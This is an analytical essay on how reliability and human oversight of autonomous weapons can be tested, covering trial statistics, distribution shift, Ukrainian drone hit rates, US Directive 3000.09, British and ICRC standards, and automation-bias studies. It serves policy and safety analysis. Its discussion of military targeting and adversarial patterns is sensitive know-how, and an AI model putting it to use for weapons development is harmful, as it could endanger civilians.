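The formula also requires the trials to match the conditions of use. Engineers call a mismatch a distribution shift. The simplest kind is a change in how often each condition occurs. Suppose a munition fails in 0.1% of flights over open country and 5% of flights over towns. If 5% of the trials are over towns, its overall failure rate in testing will be about 0.35%. In a campaign with 60% of flights over towns, the same munition would fail about 3% of the time, almost nine times as often. Testers can correct for this if they have measured both rates, but they can't correct for conditions they never tested.

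Machine learning makes untried conditions more dangerous. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that performance often falls rapidly outside the training data, sometimes because of differences that a human would consider irrelevant. In their hypothetical example, a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe might do badly in the tropics, and repeated adjustments to improve its European scores could make it worse elsewhere. There are signs of a similar gap in Ukraine, where drones recognise targets from up to two kilometres away in optimal conditions but from one kilometre on average in combat, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025).

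Adding up trials only makes sense if they all test the same system. If a munition passes 300 trials, but engineers update its software after every 50, then each version has passed only 50. On its own, that limits the failure rate to about 5.8%. Earlier versions provide some evidence about later ones, but how much depends on the update. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do, and that the only way to become confident in a repair seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards. CSIS reports that target-recognition models in Ukraine need continuous updates as the enemy gets better at evading them, so a long record for one version may never exist.

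The worst problem is that an enemy can deliberately create difficult scenes, whereas random trials measure only how often the weapon encounters them by chance. Suppose a pattern of stripes makes the munition mistake a bus for a tank, and the pattern occurs naturally in one scene in 10,000. A programme of 2,995 random trials would miss it about 74% of the time, and the testers would correctly conclude that the failure rate was below 0.1%. If the enemy discovered the pattern and painted it on buses to discredit the attackers, the munition could fail every time it encountered one. Adversarial tests are more likely to find such patterns than extra random trials are.

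### Why testing alone can't prove very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced these limits decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this isn't unreasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

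In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. With one copy on test, the first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear on average. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years, and testers would need more than one failure for a good estimate.

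Faster testing helps only systems that handle inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli found that if a program handled one input a day, and testers could check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.32 years. But flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at that speed would save no time.

A loitering munition may decide to attack only once per flight, but if its camera takes ten pictures a second for half an hour, its classifier processes 18,000 pictures. If errors were independent, an error rate of one in 10,000 per picture would give an 83% chance of at least one false alarm per flight, and a rate of one in a million would give a 1.8% chance. Successive pictures are similar, so their errors are not independent and these figures are only a rough guide, but they show why a low error rate per picture may still be too high for a whole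 flight.

Littlewood and Strigini start instead from perfect performance, asking what an observer can learn from it, and reach the same conclusion. If the observer knew nothing about a program beforehand and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. The observer would need to watch a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

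The best-known version of the argument concerns driverless cars. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the zero-failure formula to show that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate at least that level of safety with 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars at least match the human injury rate.

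Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, used accident data from several places and a different criterion for fatal crashes, and concluded that only millions of miles are usually necessary. His figure for Sweden, however, was 1.9 billion miles, because Swedish drivers already have so few fatal crashes. The amount of testing therefore depends heavily on the safety target. Carmakers can base theirs on national accident statistics, but public records contain no comparable count of how often soldiers attack the wrong target per decision to fire.

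Weapons may not need to be as reliable as airliners. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because a simple, conservative design may be safer for its users but easier for an enemy to defeat. But the standards for explosives are already too strict to confirm by testing. According to Sparrow and colleagues, the American military fields systems containing explosives after analyses that typically put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million.

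A programme might be able to afford 30 live shots of the complete munition, 3,000 flights of its search software on reusable drones, and three million test images for its perception model. If there were no failures and the assumptions held, these tests would support upper limits on the failure rate of about one in ten, one in a thousand and one in a million respectively. Only the first limit applies to the complete munition, so it would be a serious mistake to quote one in a million as the weapon's failure rate.

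### What the replies have to assume

Simulation provides far more trials, but those trials measure failures in the simulator. A million runs without a failure would show that the simulated failure rate is at most about three in a million. If the simulator leaves out something that causes failures in 1% of real flights, more simulated runs won't reveal it. To show that fewer than 0.1% of real flights fail in ways the simulator misses, testers would need about 2,995 real flights without such a failure.

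*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, describes a non-military case in which engineers tested a robotic gripper for collecting space debris, both in simulation and on a physical rig. Some requirements that the gripper seemed to meet in simulation ran into the limits of the real hardware.

Bayesian methods let testers take earlier evidence into account. Testers begin with a probability for each possible failure rate and update those probabilities after each trial. If they start by treating all failure rates as equally likely, 298 clean trials give a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, nearly the same number as the classical formula gives. If they instead count 200 clean flights by an earlier munition as though the new one had flown them, they need 98 new clean trials, or 198 if they give the old flights half weight.

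The hundred-flight difference comes entirely from a judgement about how similar the two munitions are, and Littlewood and Strigini say that no convincing measure of similarity exists for software. A manufacturer's good record doesn't help much. If its last five designs all met a very high standard, and the assessor began with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is six in seven. In another of their examples, testers want to claim an even chance that a system will last a million hours, but are willing to run it for only 1,000. They more or less have to believe the claim before they start. Bayesian methods are still worth using, because assessors have to write down their assumptions, which lets critics challenge them.

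To produce a reliability growth curve, testers plot how often the system fails as engineers fix each fault, then extend the curve to predict future performance. The Department of Defense suggests plotting major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions on such curves. Littlewood and Strigini accept that these predictions can be accurate for modest levels of reliability, if the tests are representative. However, the gains get smaller as testing goes on, because testers find the frequent faults first. In their data from a command and control system, the total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

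Butler and Finelli tried extending such growth curves to aviation standards. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six repairs. Even if that rate of improvement continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet those standards, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The curves also usually assume that repairs work. This is especially doubtful for a neural network, since retraining it to recognise tractors may change how it classifies other vehicles. The Department of Defense adds that most growth models do not account for changes in the environment. A growth curve can therefore help show whether a programme is making progress, but it is poor evidence of how the weapon will perform in its next war.

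With stratified sampling, testers divide the conditions into groups, such as fog over a village, and test each group separately. They can then concentrate on the dangerous groups and recalculate the overall failure rate when the mix of conditions changes. The calculation assumes that they know the mix and that the flights within each group are alike. Showing with 95% confidence that one group's failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, or 1,794 for six groups. To have 95% confidence in all six claims at once, testers need about 477 per group, or 2,862 altogether. For the 2,400 combinations in the table of weather, clutter, decoys, jamming and civilian vehicles, even 299 flights each would take almost 200 years at ten a day. In practice, testers have to merge groups, and the average for a merged group can hide a rare failure.

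For weapons, the most useful response to this problem is to narrow the operating envelope, because that reduces how much testers have to prove. If an army will use a munition only over open country in clear weather, testers don't have to test it in fog or over villages. Choosing places with few civilian vehicles also raises precision. In the earlier example, the share of wrong selections would fall from 34% to 1% if half the objects there were valid targets.

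The army then has to keep the weapon inside the envelope. Suppose testers show a failure rate of 0.1% inside it, but 2% of missions stray outside, where the weapon fails 20% of the time. The overall failure rate would be about 0.5%, and four-fifths of the failures would come from the missions that strayed. Evidence about the timer, the navigation and the commander's choice of area would then be more useful than another thousand flights inside the envelope.

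### Hit rates in Ukraine

Combat seems to solve the problem of realism, and there is now a great deal of combat in Ukraine, where both sides use AI-powered drones. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful engagements from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. It based its study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom have an interest in high figures. It also says that the forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a particular point of the target, so an attack may count as a success even if it would fail a stricter standard.

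These figures mostly measure how often a drone reaches a target that a person has chosen. CSIS states that people still made the engagement decisions and that the systems typically didn't find, select and attack targets on their own. So an 80% hit rate would be almost no evidence of how often an autonomous weapon would choose the wrong target.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. In a Reuters interview carried by The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official said that most units flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, hit 30 to 50% of their targets, while new pilots sometimes managed only 10%. The official predicted that AI could achieve around 80%. That would be eight times the hit rate of new pilots at 10%, but only 1.6 times that of units at 50%. If an army gave the new drones to its best pilots and compared them with everyone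 else, it would overstate the benefit. This is a real possibility because AI-enhanced drones were scarce. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, a year in which it built almost two million drones.

The hit rate also depends on whether the count begins at launch or at the final approach. According to Euromaidan Press's summary of a *Forbes* report (2025), jamming brings down half or more of first-person-view drones before they reach the target, and developers claim a hit rate of about 80% for AI-guided drones. If half of the AI-guided drones were lost on the way and 80% of the rest hit something, the rate per launch would be 40%. Front-line commanders reported mixed results, and the article describes human pilots as still superior.

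There is some reason to believe the improvement is real. A drone that can follow its target without a radio link should do better when the enemy jams the link. CSIS also reports that units now often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, which fits the change in hit rates but isn't independent confirmation, because it comes from the same study. The evidence that the guidance helps is reasonably good. The evidence on how much it helps is much weaker, and there is almost no evidence on wrongful engagements.

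Of all failures, wrongful engagements are the most likely to be missing from combat records. Syzov (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, relays a developer's account of an experiment near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. The drones lost contact with their operator after entering the area, then searched for targets and decided to attack on their own. The developers say there were destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers in the area afterwards, but other weapons could have caused some of that damage. Without a link, remote observers could not know what the drones had assessed as possible targets, what they had missed, or whether they had hit anything that left no recognisable wreck.

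Even with a working link, the operator may be unable to check whether the software has identified a target correctly. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report on how Ukrainian forces use AI, Martyshchenko quotes praise for software that marks a target from a kilometre away, when the drone's pilot may not see it. This is an advantage in combat, but the pilot can't verify the identification without seeing the object.

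Missing outcomes can leave a hit rate uncertain even when the number of launches is large. If an army launches 1,000 drones, observes 700 of the attacks and counts 560 hits, it can report a hit rate of 80%. The true rate could be anywhere from 56%, if the other 300 all missed, to 86%, if they all hit. The missing cases are unlikely to be typical, because the jamming or bad weather that hides an attack may also make it fail.

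Recordings from the drones would be more useful than totals. Syzov also reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to its library for training military AI. If developers kept some of that footage out of the training set, testers could use it to measure how often a model confuses real civilian vehicles with military ones. To turn combat results into a failure rate, an army would have to log every launch, including those with unknown outcomes, and send someone other than the operator or the manufacturer to establish what each drone hit.

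## What do design standards require, and what do they assume about people?

The United States was the first country to issue a formal policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). A weapons programme can satisfy some of its clauses only with test results, but it can satisfy others by providing a button, a display or a manual and assuming that people will use it properly. An oversight assumption is an assumption of this kind about the human operator, for example that they have enough time and a working link.

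### The directive clause by clause

| Requirement | What would satisfy the wording |
|---|---|
| Realistic testing against an enemy who adapts | Measured results |
| Limits of time and area | Measured results for the machine, plus an assumption that the commander chose sensible limits |
| A design that allows appropriate levels of human judgment | A design feature plus an assumption before development, and a demonstration before fielding |
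| An understandable interface | A design feature, plus an assumption that operators understand it under pressure |
| Clear procedures for deactivation | A control and a manual, plus an assumption that the operator has time and a link |
| Trained operators | A certificate, plus an assumption that the training lasts |
| Checks after changes to the weapon | Measured results |

The directive's main requirement is that a weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Its glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "fielding", but not this phrase. Because the design only has to allow judgment, a weapon with a good display and an abort button could comply even if its operator never looked at the display.

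The directive's wording becomes stricter as a programme advances. Before development, reviewers check that the design includes what people need to exercise judgment. Before fielding, they check that the weapon and its interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow that judgment. This second review requires evidence, but the directive doesn't specify who should operate the weapon, for how long, or what counts as passing, so a short session with the manufacturer's best pilot might be enough if the reviewers didn't object.

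The testing clauses are the most demanding. Testers have to examine how the weapon performs in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, and they have to look for unanticipated behaviour. Trials against unconcealed, parked tanks would not be enough. However, the directive sets the standard of proof as "sufficient confidence", without specifying a failure rate to rule out or a level of statistical confidence. It makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It also explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, because a weapon could reach the lowest possible level by never attacking anything. That is reasonable, but someone still has to choose the acceptable level.

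Limits of time and area are easier to verify. The hypothetical munition from the earlier sections searches an area ten kilometres square for half an hour. Testers can cut its data link, let it reach the boundary and see whether it stops. When a weapon can't finish within its limits, the directive allows it either to end the engagement or to obtain more input from the operator before continuing. Without a link, it can only end the engagement. The limits also have to match the commander's intentions, and no test of the munition can establish that they do. If the commander draws the square over a busy road, the munition can stay inside it and still kill civilians.

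The directive requires the interface to provide displays that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These procedures don't guarantee that the operator can stop an attack. The definition of an operator-supervised weapon is stricter. It requires a design that lets operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which assumes they will have enough time to do so.

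The directive also requires testing to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy with new data. Reprogramming helps them correct mistakes and keep up with an enemy's decoys, but every update makes earlier trials less relevant, so testers must check after each change that critical safety features still work.

Finally, commanders must use a weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing and operator training. This requirement ties the test results to actual use. For example, operators of the Altius confirm each attack, and a commander who wanted to drop that step would generally need senior approval first, unless the new use fell under an exemption. The rule works only if commanders know about it and obey it during a war.

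### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

A Pentagon directive requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, checking seven conditions each time. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, describes the review in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* as a simple checklist based on existing rules. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written in 2022 about the previous version, calls the review incredibly rigorous and notes that no part of the Pentagon had yet attempted it. Both descriptions could be fair, because the conditions are familiar but assembling evidence for them takes a lot of work. The directive also sets few thresholds for passing, so the rigour of a review depends largely on the reviewers.

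The directive exempts several groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same restriction on targets
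- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment

The exemption for defensive weapons depends partly on an operator's supervision, but a supervisor has the least time to think during sudden and massed attacks. Better reasons for the exemption are that incoming missiles contain no people and that navies have used Phalanx for decades. Those reasons would apply almost as well without a supervisor. They apply less well to a new machine-learning weapon with no service record, which could qualify for the same exemption.

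The directive doesn't cover mines at all, so the CAPTOR mine would fall outside it, as would cyber weapons and unarmed drones.

In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause sets no time limit. It does not cover the testing requirements, so a system would still have to be tested, but the results would not be independently checked.

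In 2022, CSIS said that repeating the full review every time developers retrained a weapon's model could make it impossible to keep the weapon up to date, and suggested that reviewers approve the retraining process instead. Under the directive's 2023 text, a modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. The directive doesn't define how much difference is substantial. For example, retraining a model on 10,000 new images of tanks might not count as changing its algorithm, but could still change which tractors it mistakes for tanks.

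Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes, but judged that it did not adequately address the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks.

### Does American policy require a human in the loop?

Contrary to common belief, American policy does not require a human in the loop, which usually means that a person must approve each attack. Horowitz points out that the phrase was intentionally left out of the directive. When the Pentagon released the 2023 version, he also told reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

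Senior officers have made the same mistake. CSIS quotes an army colonel in charge of requirements for counter-drone weapons as saying in February 2021 that Pentagon policy required a human to authorise the engagement at some point. Two months later, a four-star general said that a human had to be part of any decision to use lethal force against another person, and thought this was well within current policy. The colonel's mistake is especially striking because the directive exempts some defensive counter-drone weapons even from senior review.

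After the directive was rewritten in 2023, a Pentagon official still states in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop". The official may have meant that a human is always responsible for using the weapon, which is a much weaker claim than that a human approves each target.

Horowitz uses examples to explain what the policy does require. With Phalanx, a commander authorises its use and an operator switches it to automatic mode when there are too many threats for a person to track. Horowitz also imagines an air-to-air missile with AI targeting, launched where communications don't work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which finds its own target and can't be called back. Horowitz still counts this as human judgment, because accountable people made informed decisions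 before the launch. An autonomous tank would probably need much more oversight and a narrower mission, since it could meet a far wider variety of situations and targets.

On this reading, human judgment can end before the weapon selects a target, so testers should collect different evidence. If nobody can recall a missile after launch, an abort button is irrelevant, and it matters much more whether the commander could have predicted what the missile would attack. Testers could describe 20 situations to a group of commanders, ask what the weapon would do in each, and compare the answers with trial results. The directive requires training commanders to understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations, but it doesn't explicitly require a test like this.

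The United States also opposes the phrase "meaningful human control", which many campaigners and states use to mean that people must keep real control over attacks. Horowitz says the phrase implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons have. That fairly describes a missile that homes in on its target after launch, but it doesn't show that the same supervision is enough when the missile also chooses the target.

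Horowitz worries that the confusion discourages the armed forces from developing weapons the policy allows. It could also weaken testing, because a legislator who thinks a person approves every attack has less reason to ask how often the machine selects the wrong target.

### The update ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. No update appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public standard, though the Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never be public.

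The memorandum gives some idea of what an update might contain. It directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to ensure that all the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability means performing as required "under given conditions", which trials can measure. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended conditions, which will be hard to verify because testers usually have the least evidence about how a weapon performs outside its operating envelope.

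Controllability means the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Taken literally, this requires more than the directive does, because nobody can correct Horowitz's missile after launch. The words "as needed" may permit the missile, but an update would have to clarify this.

The directive's scope is also disputed. It applies to weapon systems, which readers usually take to mean the drone or the missile. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues that the update should also cover software that selects targets and directs weapons, because the decision to strike may be made there. A planning agent that chose and ordered strikes without an operator would then need the same kind of testing as a munition. This would close a gap, but CSIS would include any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That could be read to cover intelligence software that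 never commands a weapon, so the Pentagon would need a clearer boundary to decide what to test.

According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. The bill also refers to appropriate levels of human judgment without specifying what they are. It had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it.

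### British, Red Cross and UN requirements

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in 2024. It covers all military AI, whereas the American directive covers only weapons. It puts into practice five principles that the ministry announced in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

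These principles also mix measurement with assumptions about people. Systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, which requires test results. The people who work with the systems must understand them appropriately, and designers must build in ways to support that understanding. A programme might try to meet the requirements on understanding with an explanatory display and a training course, without measuring how much anyone understood.

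British policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack either. The ministry's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which can mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. If the army relied on supervision to keep the hypothetical munition safe, testers would have to measure how quickly operators react. If it relied on limits, they would have to check whether the munition stays within them and how well commanders choose them.

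The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies less on the operator. Its 2021 position is a proposal for new law, but much of it could serve as a design standard. It would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. It would restrict all others through a combination of measures, such as:

- allowing only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks
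- limiting how long, how widely and on what scale a weapon operates
- using weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- making sure that people can supervise the weapon effectively and deactivate it in time

The ICRC's rules would probably allow the munition's library of armoured vehicles, but they would not allow a search over an inhabited town. Excluding towns would also make the munition easier to test. The rules still make assumptions about people. The condition "no civilians present" depends on what the commander knows, and it can stop being true ten minutes after launch if a bus turns onto the road.

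The UN expert group's draft has similar limits on area and duration. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final report the group adopted in September as heavily watered down.

Midway through the November review conference in Geneva, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Løvold, who favours binding rules, reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and objected to a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The states removed both and agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

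The existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but the UN text doesn't yet require any state to give a weapon an abort function or to test whether its operators can use one. For now, those requirements have to come from national standards.

### The assumptions and how to test them

The texts rely on at least six oversight assumptions, though they rarely state them as conditions that could turn out to be false.

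| Assumption | How standards rely on it | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | The operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage | Time from alert to abort, compared with the time from target selection to impact, including the slowest reactions and the shortest warnings |
| Adequate information | The display shows what the weapon is doing | The share of wrong selections that operators catch, and of correct ones that they stop by mistake, using only the real display |
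| A working link | The weapon can receive an abort order or further instructions | The share of orders that arrive in time under realistic jamming and at maximum range |
| Authority to refuse | The operator can act on a doubt | Written rules, and exercises in which stopping an attack means delaying or contradicting a commander |
| Competence | Training produces people who understand the weapon's limits | Unannounced tests of ordinary crews months after training, including predictions of what the weapon will do |
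| A tolerable number of weapons per person | One person can supervise everything assigned to them | The same tests of reaction time and detection with one, two, four and eight weapons |

Testers can apply the same statistics to people as to machines. Suppose a safety claim requires operators to stop at least 95% of wrongful engagements. If the trials were independent, stopping 59 out of 59 would show this with 95% confidence. The trials need real people who don't know when the weapon will make a mistake. Testing the same operator 59 times would be much weaker evidence than testing 59 different operators once each.

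The number of weapons per operator needs particular care, because the average workload can look manageable even when the peaks aren't. Suppose an operator supervises four munitions, each of which sends an alert every two minutes on average, and each alert takes 20 seconds to check. Checking alerts should then take up two-thirds of the operator's time. But if the alerts arrive at random, there is about a 39% chance that one of the other three munitions will send an alert while the operator is still checking the first. If the munitions attack unless someone stops them, the second may attack before the operator has checked its alert.

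All six assumptions also have to hold at the same time. If each held in 95% of engagements, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 74%. In practice they are likely to fail together, since a large attack could bring heavy jamming, less time for each decision and more weapons for each operator. Over a whole war, all six might then hold in more than 74% of engagements, but the failures would be concentrated in the battles where supervision mattered most.

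### What design standards do well

Design standards apply from the first drawing, but testers can't measure a weapon until it exists, and by then changing it may be expensive. Under the American directive, reviewers can reject a weapon before formal development because its design leaves no way to limit the area of an attack. If testers found the same problem in live trials, the manufacturer might have to redesign the munition's computer and navigation.

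Standards can also force designers to include fail-safes. Data links, independent timers and self-destruct mechanisms add cost and weight without improving the hit rate, so a company competing on price and performance has a reason to omit them. If every competitor has to include a way of ending an engagement, no one gains an advantage by leaving it out.

A timer that ends every search after half an hour is especially valuable for faults that are too rare to test. Showing that a fault occurs less than once in a million flights would take about three million trials without a failure. The timer limits how long the munition can keep searching after such a fault, even if nobody predicted the cause, though it doesn't make the fault less common. Testers still have to show that the timer works, including when the main computer fails, but that is a much smaller task than finding every fault in the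 main computer. The timer limits the harm, but it can't prevent a wrong attack in the first minute or make the munition good at choosing targets.

Standards also assign duties. The American directive names the offices that must oversee developmental tests, approve certain operational test plans, certify that operators have been trained, and monitor weapons after fielding. If a munition attacks a tractor after an untested software update, investigators can use the directive to find out whose job it was to require another test, which they could not learn from a list of trial results.

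### Conforming on paper

The weakness specific to these standards is that a weapon can meet every written requirement even when an assumption about its operator is false. Suppose the hypothetical munition has an abort button, a clear display, an approved manual, a reliable link and a certified operator. It flies at 40 metres a second and takes 1.5 seconds to classify an object it detects. If it detects a vehicle from 1,000 metres away, its operator has about 23 seconds to stop the attack. If the operator needs 12 seconds to notice the alert, check the picture and press the button, the design seems to leave plenty of time.

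But in the earlier example of live flights, the munition sometimes recognised a vehicle from only 300 metres away, which would leave the operator six seconds. The abort order arrives too late whenever the munition first recognises its target from less than 540 metres away. More tests of the button, the display and the link would confirm that each works, but would not reveal that the munition can reach its target faster than the operator can abort the attack.

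Engineers can sometimes replace a false assumption with a requirement for the machine. They could program the munition to ignore any target that it first recognises from less than 540 metres away, and testers could check this without an operator. The operator would have more time, but the munition would ignore some real tanks and its hit rate would fall. The 540-metre limit would also still depend on the 12-second figure. If that figure came from a rested operator watching one munition in a quiet room, it could be far too low for a tired operator watching four.

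## Does the human overseer do what the standard assumes?

The 12 seconds that the munition's operator needs to stop an attack is an invented figure. No armed force appears to have published how often its operators catch a weapon's mistakes, or how quickly. Most of the public evidence comes from experiments with volunteers and investigations of disasters.

A person can fail to correct a machine by acting on its wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or by doing nothing because it raised no alarm, which they call an error of omission. Errors of commission are the main danger when someone has to approve each attack, while errors of omission are the main danger when the weapon attacks unless someone stops it. The experiments with military tasks deal almost entirely with errors of commission.

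### Who follows bad advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including Britain, France, Japan, Russia and China. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each picture. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether it was right.

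Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate was about 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a modest amount, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They may be right, but switching isn't necessarily a mistake, because the adviser was right about half the time. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have got 50%, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

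Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. This time the researchers separated good advice from bad, and used only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to check the answer. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4–12.1% and 15.0–21.3%, don't overlap. (The paper also gives lower figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are shares of all the trials, including those with good advice.)

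The cadets' result is encouraging for armies, but it doesn't mean they caught 92% of the AI's mistakes. Some had already chosen the wrong answer, and the AI gave the same one. The comparison with the public also can't show that West Point's training made the difference. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, against the public's 52%. They also volunteered, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. Statistical adjustment helps with some of these differences, but attendance at West Point wasn't randomly assigned.

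Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treat this as a sign that people distrust algorithms. The figure is probably far too high, because it seems to include almost every easier round with AI advice, even those in which a cadet was right from the start and had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should be about 524 such trials, and the comparison includes 516.

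The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and 4.6% when it was still in testing, although both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. Kahn and colleagues regard this difference as well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible outside the laboratory. But it also means that a good test record can make operators less likely to catch the failures that testers missed. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that similarly found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

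Neither experiment measured errors of omission, because participants never had to notice a mistake without a prompt. Participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator often sees the machine's classification first. Their mistakes could not kill anyone. The results are reasonable evidence about a young officer who checks one recommendation at a time, but weak evidence about a tired sergeant who has been watching four munitions for half an hour.

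### Patriot and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in all. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. It began with errors in Patriot's automated tracking and identification, which an organisational habit of relying on the automatic settings made worse.

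In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado, which Patriot had classified as a missile that homes in on radars. The inquiry found that the Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the software, and that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. It put the time they had to decide at about a minute. ARI, an American AI policy group, puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. If the British figure is right, the crew had enough time to question the classification but had not been trained to recognize when they should.

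After the Tornado was lost, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step. According to ARI, which relies on an account by the Patriot specialist John Hawley, this safeguard failed in the second shootdown. A tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status as a preparation, and the system fired automatically. The director either didn't know it would or had forgotten. This looks more like a misunderstanding of the controls than like a human approving a machine's decision without real scrutiny, which is how ARI presents it. The director took the deliberate step without meaning to fire, so a standard that only required a human action before each launch would have been satisfied.

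The crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, made nearly the opposite mistake. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry did not go quite that far. It found that the ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing normally and transmitting a civilian code, although crew members had reported that it was descending towards them. The inquiry thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read largely correct data.

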